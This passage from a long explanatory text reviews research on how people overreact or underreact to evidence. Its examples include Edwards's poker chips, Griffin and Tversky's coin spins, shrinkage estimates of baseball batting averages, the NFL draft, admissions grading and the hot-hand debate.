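Neglecting a base rate doesn't always make people overreact, either. In the firm where a quarter of the workers were weak, forgetting the base rate raised the estimated chance that the newcomer was weak from 69% to 87%. If three quarters of the workers were weak instead, the same five tries would justify an estimate of 95%, but someone who forgot the base rate would still say 87%. The neglect exaggerates the effect of a sample only when the sample and the base rate favor different conclusions.

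### Edwards's bags of poker chips

In the 1960s, psychologists thought that people's main fault was changing their minds too slowly. Ward Edwards set out the evidence in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), using this example. One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. You pick a bag at random and draw 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. You get 8 red and 4 blue. What is the chance that you have the mostly red bag?

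Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, and the other four multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the answer is 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. That corresponds to a c of 0.25 to 0.41, so they treat the twelve chips as if there were only three to five. Edwards estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should.

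The two bags were equally likely, so base-rate neglect can't explain the error. Edwards considered several other explanations. People might underestimate how much a sample reveals, or they might understand the evidence from each chip well enough but combine it badly. They might also dislike giving answers close to 0% or 100%.

The problem may also be hard because the answer depends only on the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips. Four reds in 4 draws, 8 reds in 12 and 52 reds in 100 all justify the same 97%. But the proportions of red are 100%, 67% and 52%, so anyone who judges by proportion will find the first sample much more convincing than the last.

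### Strength and weight

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its weight, or how reliable it is. The strength of a letter of recommendation is how warmly the writer praises the student, and its weight depends on how well the writer knows the student. In a series of coin tosses, strength is the proportion of heads and weight is the number of tosses. Griffin and Tversky argued that people first base their confidence on the strength of the evidence and then adjust too little for its weight.

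To test this, they told participants that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, but not which side. Participants saw the results of some spins and said how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. As with the poker chips, only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. Each of the four cases below has five more heads than tails, so the odds are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the correct answer is 88%. The last column shows the c that would produce the median answers.

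| Result | Proportion of heads | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 100% | 88% | 92.5% | 1.24 |
| 7 heads in 9 spins | 78% | 88% | 77% | 0.60 |
| 11 heads in 17 spins | 65% | 88% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 58% | 88% | 60% | 0.20 |

People were slightly too confident after five spins and far too cautious after 33. In the last three rows, the median answer is within three points of the proportion of heads, as if many people had reported the proportion as their confidence. People were willing to go above 90% in the first row, so a dislike of extreme answers cannot fully explain the results of experiments like Edwards's.

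This largely reconciles the two traditions. Edwards used moderately large samples with unremarkable proportions, and people reacted too little. Tversky and Kahneman's questionnaires often used small samples or vivid descriptions, which had high strength and low weight. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) showed in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* that strength and weight also affect trading, prices and wealth in laboratory markets.

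The underreaction in the table is much larger than the overreaction. The overreaction, from 88% to 92.5%, is an error of under five points, while the answer for 33 spins is 28 points too low. If Benjamin's doubts about the overreaction are right, the imbalance is even greater. In a review of about 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers on problems of this kind, Benjamin concluded that people usually give the evidence too little weight. The shortfall grows with the sample size and with how informative each observation is.

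### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues noticed that the papers Benjamin reviewed only tested single signals strong enough to justify a belief of at least 60%. If underreaction grows with the strength of the signal, it might disappear or reverse for weaker signals.

Their first experiment, the one with the crossover at 64%, tested this. A computer picked a green or purple deck with equal probability. Participants knew exactly how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the deck was green. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to work out. Few people would see at once, for example, that a deck with 202 diamonds out of 337 cards is 60% diamonds. Accurate answers raised participants' chances of a $100 bonus instead of a $10 one, although only five of the 500 received a bonus.

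While people roughly doubled the weakest signals, they treated the strongest as only about two thirds as strong as they were. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this formula fits the average answers well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, someone who sees a card that justifies 55% will say about 56.5%, and someone who sees a card that justifies 90% will say about 83%. The overreaction is small in percentage points because very weak evidence is still weak when doubled. The formula's answer is at most about 1.5 points too high, but it can be up to 7 points too low. In the follow-up with two to four decks, people switched from overreacting to underreacting at 68%, and the largest overshoot was about 3 points. These figures are averages, and some people overreacted much more.

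Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way a signal points but only roughly how strong it is. If you are unsure how strong a signal is, it makes sense to assume it's closer to average. This is shrinkage applied to the strength of the evidence instead of to the estimate, and it makes weak signals seem too strong and strong ones too weak. Both errors were larger in people who did badly on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and both shrank with practice.

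People also paid too much for weak evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, participants could buy up to three cards, starting at 50 cents for the first. Most bought at least one even when a card justified a belief of only 52.5% or 55% and so was worth less than it cost. When each card justified a belief of 73%, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% of participants bought fewer.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in a more natural setting. They asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after a player made or missed a shot, and compared the answers with estimates based on past games. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. The switch came in the third quarter. Because the fans were judging the outcome of a game rather than a player's ability, the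 study only partly tests how people estimate human performance.

Small overreactions may add up when weak news arrives constantly, as it does in markets. We can test whether prices move too much without knowing the correct price at each moment. The test measures the uncertainty of a belief p as p × (1 − p). A belief that starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero once the outcome is known. If people update correctly, the squared changes in their belief must add up to 0.25 on average, and a larger average total means that they overreact. Researchers applied this test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little near the end. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before they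 expired.

### Small samples that contain weak evidence

The crossover does not hold for every kind of evidence. In Griffin and Tversky's experiment, 5 heads in 9 spins justified only 60% confidence, weak enough evidence that Augenblick and colleagues would expect overreaction. But people underreacted, with a median answer of 55%, and of 54.5% for 9 heads in 17 spins, which also justified 60%.

The likely reason is that the evidence came in many pieces. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people reacted less to three cards than to a single card that justified the same belief. So when people see a small sample of weak observations, they overestimate how much each one tells them but don't fully account for how many there are, and these two errors have opposite effects on their estimates.

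*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model that allows for this. The strength of a signal depends on several features, such as the number of observations and how different the possibilities are. People start from a typical strength learned from experience and adjust it too little, and only for the features they notice. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, this pattern may not hold, as seems to have happened with the 17 spins.

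Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave people the same information and asked some questions about the underlying state and others about what would happen next. People underreacted when they inferred the state but overreacted when they revised their forecasts. A manager might therefore be too slow to decide that a newcomer is weak but too quick to predict that the newcomer will have a bad month.

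In the earlier example of the firm with two kinds of worker, the newcomer's five tries have a likelihood ratio of 6.75. By the formula above, a manager will treat this ratio as about 4.2. (The formula comes from single cards, so the true reaction to five separate tries may be weaker.) A manager who uses the base rate fully will put the chance that the newcomer is weak at 58%, well below the correct 69%. A manager who ignores the base rate will say 81%, which an onlooker would see as an overreaction, even though both managers give the five tries too little weight.

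The claim that people overreact is therefore best supported for a single piece of weak evidence and, less securely, for a very small sample with a lopsided result. Base-rate neglect can also look like overreaction when the base rate points the opposite way from the evidence. But it is wrong to say that people generally overreact to evidence, because they changed their minds too little in response to most of the samples in these experiments.

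## How much a few results reveal about a person's ability

The right reaction to a few results from a worker or athlete depends on how much people differ in ability and how much luck affects the results. Anyone judging them has to estimate both, whereas an experimenter who fills bags with poker chips decides how much a sample will reveal.

### Ability, chance and reliability

Statisticians usually treat a result as the sum of two parts:

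result = ability + chance

Ability here means the average a person would reach over a very long run of similar tries. Chance is whatever changes from one try to the next, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008), for example, treats a baseball player's record as the result of a true but unknown success rate. The model assumes that ability stays the same throughout, which believers in the "hot hand" (spells of unusually good form) would dispute.

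When many people take the same test, their scores vary partly because some are better than others and partly by chance. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the lasting differences:

reliability = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of chance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Reliability ranges from 0, when everyone is equally able and the scores contain no information about who is better, to 1, when chance plays no part.

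In the 1920s, the American educational psychologist Truman Kelley used reliability to estimate a person's ability from their score:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Averaging over more tries reduces the effect of chance but not the differences in ability, so reliability rises with the number of tries. If k is the variance due to chance in a single try divided by the variance of ability across people, the average of n tries has a reliability of n / (n + k).

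For success rates with a beta prior, k equals the prior weight, so Kelley's formula is equivalent to the earlier weighted average. With the earlier prior weight of 20, five tries have a reliability of 5/25, or 0.20, and the newcomer's estimate is again 64%. The calculation is the same when a language model estimates a student's ability from a few answers.

Kelley's version makes it easier to see how much depends on the spread of ability. The table compares three firms, each with an average success rate of 70%.

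| Standard deviation of workers' true success rates | Reliability of 5 tries | Reliability of 20 tries | Reliability of 100 tries | Correct estimate after 2 successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 64% |
| 19 points | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 55% |

A manager who says 55% is overreacting in the first two firms but is exactly right in the third. We can't tell whether a judgment of a real person is an overreaction unless we know which kind of firm that person works in.

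### Eighteen batters

Baseball is a good test of shrinkage because researchers can check an early estimate of a player's ability against the player's later results. A batting average is the share of a player's at-bats (official attempts) that produce a hit, so .400 means 40%. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 major-league players who each had exactly 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. According to Albert (2024) in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, they wanted to include an extreme performer, so they chose Roberto Clemente, who was batting .400, and then looked for others with the same number of at-bats.

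The 18 players averaged .265. Kelley's formula also needs a reliability, which we can estimate from the batters themselves. A player whose true average is .265 will vary by chance over 45 at-bats with a standard deviation of about .066. The 18 observed averages had a standard deviation of about .070, so they differed only slightly more than luck alone would make them differ. The shrinkage formula that Albert gives turns this comparison into a factor:

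factor = 1 − (18 − 3) × variance of chance / sum of squared differences from the group average

With these data, the factor is 1 − 15 × 0.00433 / 0.0824, or .212. The 15 is the number of players, 18, minus 3, a correction for having so few batters. Subtracting only 1 would halve the factor, so an estimate from 18 players is rough. Each player's estimate is therefore about a fifth as far from the group average as his observed average was. Clemente's estimate is .265 + .212 × (.400 − .265) = .294.

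| Batter | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

The squared errors for all 18 players total .077 for the raw averages and .022 for the shrunken estimates. In 1975, Efron and Morris did the calculation on a transformed scale, where chance variation has about the same spread for every batter. On that scale, shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a similar proportion, from 17.56 to 5.01, and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

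Clemente was one of the other three. His raw average was .054 too high, and his estimate on the transformed scale, .290, was .056 too low. On the ordinary scale, his estimate was .294, which was .052 too low, so shrinkage barely reduced the error. The formula treated the 18 players as interchangeable, but Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter. A fan who knew this and guessed higher than .294 would have been using a better prior.

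Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far shrinkage could move any player from his own average. One limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and cut the total error by another tenth. A tighter limit raised it to .351, even closer to the truth, but made the total error larger than with full shrinkage, because it also kept the estimates for players who had merely been lucky or unlucky close to their own averages.

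A factor of .212 for 45 at-bats implies a k of about 167, which is the number of at-bats a player would need before his own record should count as much as the group average. That is roughly a third of a full season.

The same method works for quantities unrelated to human performance. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate had 29% more cases than expected for the ages of the people tested, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut the excess to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19%. Five results from a worker deserve a different reaction from five results from a machine only if their reliability differs or the judge knows something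 else about the worker or the machine.

### Regression to the mean and the flight instructors

The six best batters after 45 at-bats had averaged .348, but they averaged .281 over the rest of the season. The eight worst went from .206 to .264. Regression to the mean can explain both changes, even if nobody in the first group grew complacent and nobody in the second practised harder. The players with the best early records were, on the whole, both good and lucky, and their luck didn't last.

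Even a full season's results can overstate a team's ability. Albert describes a calculation by Morris that a baseball team that wins 58.5% of its games in one season has a 74% chance of doing worse in the next, even if its ability stays the same. That is close to the share of division winners that declined between 1987 and 1996.

People who don't expect regression to the mean tend to invent causes for it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* gives the best-known example. Experienced flight instructors noticed that trainees praised for a very smooth landing usually did worse on the next one, while those harshly criticized for a rough landing usually improved. The instructors concluded that criticism helps people learn and that praise does harm.

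Suppose a trainee's landings differ only by chance. If one landing is better than 90% of the trainee's landings, there is a 90% chance that the next will be worse, whatever the instructor says. After a landing worse than 90% of them, an improvement is just as likely. To find out whether criticism works, the instructors would have had to withhold it after some of the rough landings and compare the next landings with those that followed criticism.

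Regression to the mean can also hide overreaction from the person who overreacts. If an instructor takes one bad landing as a sign of carelessness and shouts at the pilot, the next landing will usually be better anyway. The improvement then seems to confirm that the pilot was careless and that shouting helped.

### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

Under Kelley's formula, predictions should be less extreme than the scores they are based on, and the difference should be greater when the scores are less reliable. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people make this adjustment. Three groups predicted the grade averages of ten students from one percentile score per student.

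The first group learned that the score was the student's percentile for grades, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second group learned that it came from a test of mental concentration, and that a person's results could vary a lot with mood and sleep. The second group's predictions should therefore have been closer to the average. But each extra percentile raised their predicted grade by .029 points, almost the same as the .030 in the first group.

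A third group heard that the scores came from a test of sense of humour, which predicted grades only loosely. Their predictions rose by .022 points per percentile. So people moderate their predictions when the evidence seems to be about something else, though Kahneman and Tversky thought this group still didn't moderate its predictions enough. People seem to miss that a relevant test can be unreliable.

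Another experiment they describe, from a 1972 master's thesis by Beyth, is closer to a manager judging a new employee. Statistics students read descriptions of seven student teachers, each giving a single practice lesson. Some rated the lesson and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later, both as percentiles. The predictions were about as extreme as the ratings, even though one lesson is a tiny sample of anyone's teaching and a lot can change in five years.

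Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this overreaction. Officers on an Israeli army selection board spent several days testing and observing candidates, then predicted the grades that the successful ones would get in officer school. The officers knew that such predictions correlated only about .20 to .40 with the results, so the predicted grades should have varied only 20% to 40% as much as the real ones. In more than 200 cases, they varied almost exactly as much, except that the officers predicted fewer failures.

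The officers may have been trying to produce a realistic-looking set of grades instead of the best guess for each candidate. As far as the description shows, nobody paid them for accuracy. Professional sports teams, by contrast, stand to gain or lose a lot of money on such predictions.

### The football draft

Each year, teams in the National Football League (NFL), American football's top league, take turns choosing new players, mostly from universities. Teams can trade their places in the order, so the trades show how much they will give up to choose early. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2013) analysed trades made between 1983 and 2008 and found that teams valued the tenth pick about half as much as the first, and the last pick of the first round about a fifth as much.

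Valuing early picks so much more than later ones makes sense only if teams can tell the best prospects from the slightly less good ones. Massey and Thaler found that a player turned out better than the next one drafted at his position, by a measure such as games started, 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure covers all rounds of the draft, so teams may do better at the top, where the differences in value between picks are largest.

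They also estimated each player's surplus value to his team by valuing his performance at what veterans with similar records earned and subtracting his own pay. Earlier picks performed better on average, but pay rose more steeply with draft position than performance did. The average surplus was about $1.02 million per season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players. The first overall pick, the most expensive in the draft, had the lowest expected surplus in the first round.

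Massey and Thaler doubled the estimated value of the top 0.4% of players to test whether the chance of getting a superstar could justify how highly teams value early picks. The surplus still rose over the course of the first round.

Massey and Thaler attribute the overvaluation of early NFL draft picks partly to the error Kahneman and Tversky found, that people don't move their predictions far enough toward the average. A first-round player is more likely to go through a season without starting a game (15.3% of seasons) than to make the league's all-star game (12.8%), so scouts should moderate their predictions. But they also blame overconfidence and the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest bidder to be the one who overestimated most. Convention may matter too, because most teams negotiate from a shared chart of pick values that a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys drew up in 1991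 from past trades. The draft is good evidence that professionals extrapolate too far from past performance, but it doesn't isolate a reaction to a small sample, partly because scouts have often watched a prospect for years.

### Grades from lenient schools

A record can also mislead because the task was easy. In *Inflated Applicants*, Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked 23 admissions staff at a selective American university to judge nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants' colleges were equally good and selective, but the average grade at each college was 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6. Each applicant's average was 0.3 points below the college's, equal to it or 0.3 points above it, and the staff saw both figures.

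Staff admitted 72% of the applicants from lenient colleges and 12% of those from strict ones. Even a below-average student from a lenient college had a better chance of admission (30%) than an above-average student from a strict one (26%).

The staff may not have believed that the colleges were equally good. Swift and colleagues ruled this out in another experiment by assigning the grading standard at random. Six contestants guessed people's weights from photographs. For three of them, a guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds, and for the other three, only if it was within 4 pounds. Participants knew all this, saw every guess and could win money by picking the three contestants who would do best in a second round, where everyone would face the same standard. In the first round, 81% of the contestants they picked had been graded by the lenient standard.

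The researchers found a similar pattern in real applications to four business schools. When the average grade at an applicant's college was 0.17 points higher, the applicant's odds of moving up from rejection to the waiting list, or from the waiting list to admission, were 31% higher. The analysis allowed for the college's reputation, the applicant's test scores and their standing relative to classmates. High average grades might still reflect some strength of the college that the data missed, and admissions offices may not always know how strictly a college grades.

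In terms of the earlier model, these judges counted the ease of the task as ability. This error differs from sample-size neglect, and more data won't correct it, because forty grades from a lenient college are as inflated as four. But the two errors can look alike, because both lead a judge to think too highly of someone with a few impressive results.

### Estimating one's own score

When people estimate their own test scores, they often seem to underreact to how they did. Low scorers tend to overestimate their scores by a lot, while high scorers overestimate much less or underestimate. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, after two researchers who argued that people who lack the skill to answer a question also lack the skill to notice they got it wrong.

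Shrinkage could produce much the same pattern without any such difference in insight. Suppose everyone expects to get 12 questions right out of 20, and their impression of how the test went has a reliability of 0.3. By Kelley's formula, someone who got 5 right should guess about 10, and someone who got 18 right should guess about 14. These guesses are off by about 5 and 4 questions, but neither person has made a mistake in reasoning.

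Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, built a model of this kind and compared it with the original explanation. About 3,500 people answered 20 grammar questions and about 3,500 answered 20 logic questions. They then estimated their scores without seeing the answers. The average grammar score was 10.2 and the average estimate was 12.5. In logic, the average score was 9.5 and the average estimate was 10.9.

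In the model, people start with a belief about their own ability and update it by Bayes' rule, using their sense of which answers were right. That sense is wrong with probability ε, so an ε of 0.50 would be pure guesswork. When ε was the same for everyone, the model fitted best with values of 0.40 for grammar and 0.45 for logic. With an ε of 0.40, someone who got every question right would feel right about 60% of them, and someone who got every question wrong would feel right about 40%. Because this evidence is so weak, people should stay close to their initial belief.

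A second version, in which low scorers have a larger ε, fitted the data better in both tests. On the logic test, ε fell from 0.50 for a score of zero to 0.35 for a perfect score. So Dunning and Kruger seem to have been partly right that weak performers are worse at spotting their errors. But even in this version, everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence they have, and the weakest performers have the least evidence. An observer who knew the true scores could easily mistake these performers' caution for underreaction.

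Jansen and colleagues call the model rational only in the sense that people's estimates follow from their beliefs, which may be wrong. They also fixed in advance how much people think ability varies, and report that changing this assumption has similar effects to changing ε. So someone whose estimate barely changes after a test may have had little idea which answers were right, or may believe that most people are about equally good at grammar.

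## Whether people judge human performance differently from other quantities

If a worker's results are as reliable as a machine's, five results from either should change an estimate by the same amount. People may still react differently, because they hold different beliefs about workers and machines or because they think of luck more readily with one than with the other. Few experiments have had people make the same judgment about both. Most compare less closely matched things, such as metals and islanders, skills and character, or basketball players and roulette wheels.

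### One piece of metal and one obese islander

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a tribe called the Barratos. Some were given one example of each, some three and some 20, and all the examples in a sample shared a property. The students then estimated what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or Barratos men had that property, and gave their reasons.

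| Property of every example | Average estimate for the whole kind | Students who said the kind was uniform in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 94% | 31 |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 94% | 31 |
| Barratos men have brown skin | 94% | 31 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 84% | 8 |
| Shreebles are blue | 81% | 6 |
| Barratos men are obese | 58% | 5 |

These averages combine the three sample sizes. For the first three properties, the most common estimate was 100% even after a single example, so more examples could raise the estimates only a little. For obesity, the estimates clearly rose with the number of men. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about the shreebles or the obese men.

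The students had good reason to treat the two cases differently. Someone who has never seen floridium doesn't know whether it conducts electricity, but can be fairly sure that all of it does or none of it does, so testing one piece is enough to find out. Men in the same tribe differ in weight, so seeing one obese man shows little about how common obesity is among them.

The weighted average from earlier gives the same result. Suppose a judge expects 20% of the men in an unknown tribe to be obese and gives this belief the weight of 4 observations. One obese man raises the estimate to 36%, and 20 obese men out of 20 raise it to 87%. For floridium, the judge might start at 50% but give that estimate the weight of only a fiftieth of an observation, because the judge expects either nearly all pieces to conduct or almost none. One piece that conducts then raises the estimate to 99%.

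Each islander corresponds to one of a worker's tries in the earlier example of the three firms, and the tribe corresponds to the worker. Variety among the men is therefore like variation in one worker's results from one try to the next, and it makes a few results less informative. In the example of the firms, a few results counted for more when the workers differed more, but differences between workers correspond to differences between tribes.

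The students seem to have understood this. We can't tell whether they were cautious enough, because the tribe was imaginary and there is no true obesity rate among its men to compare with their answers.

Beliefs about variation are also easy to change. In 1980, Quattrone and Jones found that students generalised more from one student's choices when they thought he attended another university, perhaps because people notice more variety in their own group. Nisbett and colleagues later showed the same videotapes to 115 students at the University of Michigan. Some first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, which reminded them how alike its students were and made them generalise more from the one student they saw. A manager who thinks new recruits are all much the same may likewise judge a whole intake by its first member.

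### Skills and character

Nisbett and colleagues argued that people are more likely to think statistically about an event if they can picture it being repeated, can see that chance affects it, and live in a culture that treats it statistically. Sport meets all these conditions; for example, balls bounce unpredictably and newspapers print averages. It is much harder to say what repeating someone's helpfulness would involve. Kahneman suggested to them that people expect a short meeting with someone to give a "hologram" of that person, when it gives only a small sample of their behaviour.

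Jepson, Krantz and Nisbett tested the idea with two kinds of everyday problem. Some were about things that can be measured objectively, such as abilities, achievements and illnesses. In one, participants judged whether baseball's World Series, which can last seven games, or football's single-game Super Bowl is the better way to find the best team. Other problems were about taste or personal judgment, such as whether a student should choose a course because he enjoyed its first class, when past students had rated another course higher. An answer counted as statistical if it mentioned, for example, that anyone can get lucky once. Statistical answers made up 41% of responses to the objective problems and 12% of responses to the subjective ones.

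Fong, Krantz and Nisbett then gave both kinds of problem the same structure and still found a marked difference. But statistics may be less relevant to the subjective problems, since Henry's taste could differ from other students'. Nisbett and colleagues thought a statistical answer was right for all the problems but accepted that other experts might disagree.

In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life* (1986), Kunda and Nisbett asked people how consistent others are from one occasion to the next. The estimates were fairly accurate for abilities but far too high for social traits such as honesty and friendliness. People may judge performance better than character because performance is scored and repeated.

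But people could be more accurate about abilities than about other traits without reasoning about them any better. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019), even Walter Mischel, the best-known critic of the idea that personality is stable, accepted that people are probably consistent in their cognitive abilities. Someone who assumed that everybody is highly consistent in everything would therefore be roughly right about spelling but would greatly overestimate how consistently honest or dishonest people are.

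Psychologists also disagree about how well people judge character. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* presents the claim that people overestimate each other's consistency as one side of a dispute. In *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, Semin and Krahe (1988) discuss studies from which other psychologists had concluded that lay people estimate consistency across situations with substantial accuracy. Semin and Krahe ask whether this accuracy reflects an intuitive grasp of statistics or only knowledge of which descriptions of people are related in meaning.

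Another experiment by Nisbett and colleagues suggests that scoring matters less than experience. They told 157 students about either a football coach or a theatre director who found that the most brilliant newcomers at tryouts usually turned out only somewhat better than the rest. The students chose among five explanations, including that the newcomers had done much better than usual at the tryouts.

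| Problem | Chose the chance explanation, with experience of the activity | Chose the chance explanation, without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Football tryout | 56% | 35% |
| Acting audition | 59% | 29% |

Although acting isn't scored, students who had acted did about as well on the acting problem as students who had played team sports did on the football problem. Only 17 students had acting experience. The difference between students with and without relevant experience could be due to chance on the football problem alone, but that is unlikely when both problems are combined.

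Even in baseball, where performance is recorded in detail, people often overlook luck. In a telephone survey, researchers told statistics students who followed sports that 17 of the last 20 Rookies of the Year had done worse in their second season, and asked them why. Most gave explanations such as press attention or slacking off. Few pointed out that a player needs good luck as well as talent to win the award, although more did so near the end of the course than at the start.

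Nisbett and colleagues also thought that people allow for the difficulty of a test, since nobody calls a student brilliant for getting an A+ when the whole class got at least an A−. But people don't always do this. The admissions staff described earlier favoured applicants from lenient colleges. People probably think of chance more often when judging skills than when judging character, but they may still give a few results the wrong weight. None of these experiments measured that weight.

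### Opposite predictions from the same streak

After four heads in a row, many people expect tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a chance process is due to reverse after a run of one outcome. But many people expect a basketball player who has made four shots in a row to make the next one. This is belief in the hot hand, the idea that someone who has just succeeded several times is more likely than usual to succeed again.

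The second belief is easier to defend because nobody knows a new worker's true success rate, so a streak is evidence about it. A fair coin's chance of heads, by contrast, stays at 50% whatever has happened, so any change in the estimate is a mistake. In the firm where workers succeed 70% of the time and this knowledge counts as much as 20 observations, five successes in a row justify raising the estimate for a newcomer from 70% to 76%, since (14 + 5) / 25 = 0.76. Expecting the streak to continue is an overreaction only if the estimate exceeds 76%.

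Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer showed in 2004 that the same person can expect a random sequence to reverse and their own run of success or failure to continue. Before each of 200 spins of a simulated roulette wheel that stopped on red or blue with equal probability, 32 students predicted the colour and rated their confidence. The longer the run of one colour, the less likely they were to predict it again. But their confidence generally rose after a run of correct predictions and fell after a run of wrong ones, even though their successes were as random as the colours.

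One measure was a choice of colour and the other was a position on a confidence scale. Ayton and Fischer avoided this difference in a second experiment, where they showed 33 other students disguised sequences of 21 outcomes and asked what had produced each one. For example, students chose between a basketball player and a coin, or between a tennis player's serves and a die. They tended to attribute streaky sequences to people and rapidly alternating ones to chance devices. They even tended to attribute sequences that switched half the time to people, though a fair coin switches that often.

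Ayton and Fischer attributed both expectations to experience. Tiredness and confidence can produce real streaks in human performance, whereas in many natural processes an outcome becomes less likely after it occurs, as when cards are dealt from a pack. People may use more categories than human performance and chance devices, however. In *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, Fischer and Savranevski (2015) asked people to describe what might have produced various sequences, and found two further categories.

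Also in 2004, Bruce Burns and Bryan Corpus compared a roulette wheel with a competitive car salesman and with someone's little sister shooting baskets. Each had produced both outcomes equally often in 100 past tries. People were more likely to expect a streak to continue when the process seemed less random. So how random a process seems may matter most, and human performance usually seems less random than a wheel.

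In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) saw a problem with comparisons like this because the salesman and the sister were trying to improve, so their past success rates might be out of date, while a wheel's odds stay the same. They therefore gave people the same information about three sources: a bingo machine that drew red or blue balls and put each one back, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell, and a company whose share price rose or fell. Participants saw eight outcomes and predicted the ninth.

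In one experiment, 144 people who did not know how often each outcome occurred generally expected streaks to continue, for all three sources. Each extra outcome in a streak raised their estimate by about 5 points on average. They did not treat the analyst significantly differently from the bingo machine. Expecting a repeat was reasonable here. If eight balls are drawn and the last seven are red, and every mix of colours seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of another red is 80%.

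Another 156 people learned that each outcome occurred exactly half the time. For the bingo machine, they put the chance of a repeat below 50%, however long the streak. For the analyst and the share price, they put it above 50% once a streak reached four, and higher still for longer streaks. A further group had to choose between predicting a repeat and predicting a reversal. Only 20% to 30% predicted a repeat from the bingo machine, compared with about half for the analyst and the share price after longer streaks.

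People did not treat the analyst significantly differently from the share price in either experiment. They distinguished most clearly between a machine with known odds and everything else, which suggests that they have no special rule for human beings. Rao and Hastie think that Rabin's urn model explains the pattern best, because in that model people expect reversals when they know the success rate and revise their estimate of the rate when they don't. An analyst is an awkward example of human performance, though, since a portfolio often rises or falls with the market whatever the analyst does, and a basketball player might have produced a bigger difference.

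If the analyst's success rate was fixed at 50%, people who estimated above 50% overreacted. But they may not have believed that anyone's success rate could be so exact or so constant. Researchers can show participants that a bingo cage holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, but they can't directly show them an analyst's success rate. This makes it hard to give people the same prior for both, even with the same instructions.

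### The hot hand in basketball

For about thirty years, psychologists used basketball as a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared fans' beliefs with players' records and found no sign of a "hot hand", meaning that players were more likely to score after a run of hits. Larry Bird, for example, made 88% of his free throws after a hit and 91% after a miss, according to Macmillan Learning's *Hot and Cold Streaks in Basketball and the Stock Market*. In the study's most important test, the researchers had players take about 100 shots each and compared their shooting after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses. They concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

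Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in that test. It rested on the assumption that a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring will, on average, make 50% of the shots that follow a streak of hits. The true figure is lower. To see why, suppose you toss a fair coin three times, write down each toss that comes right after a head, and work out what share of those tosses are heads.

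| Three tosses | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
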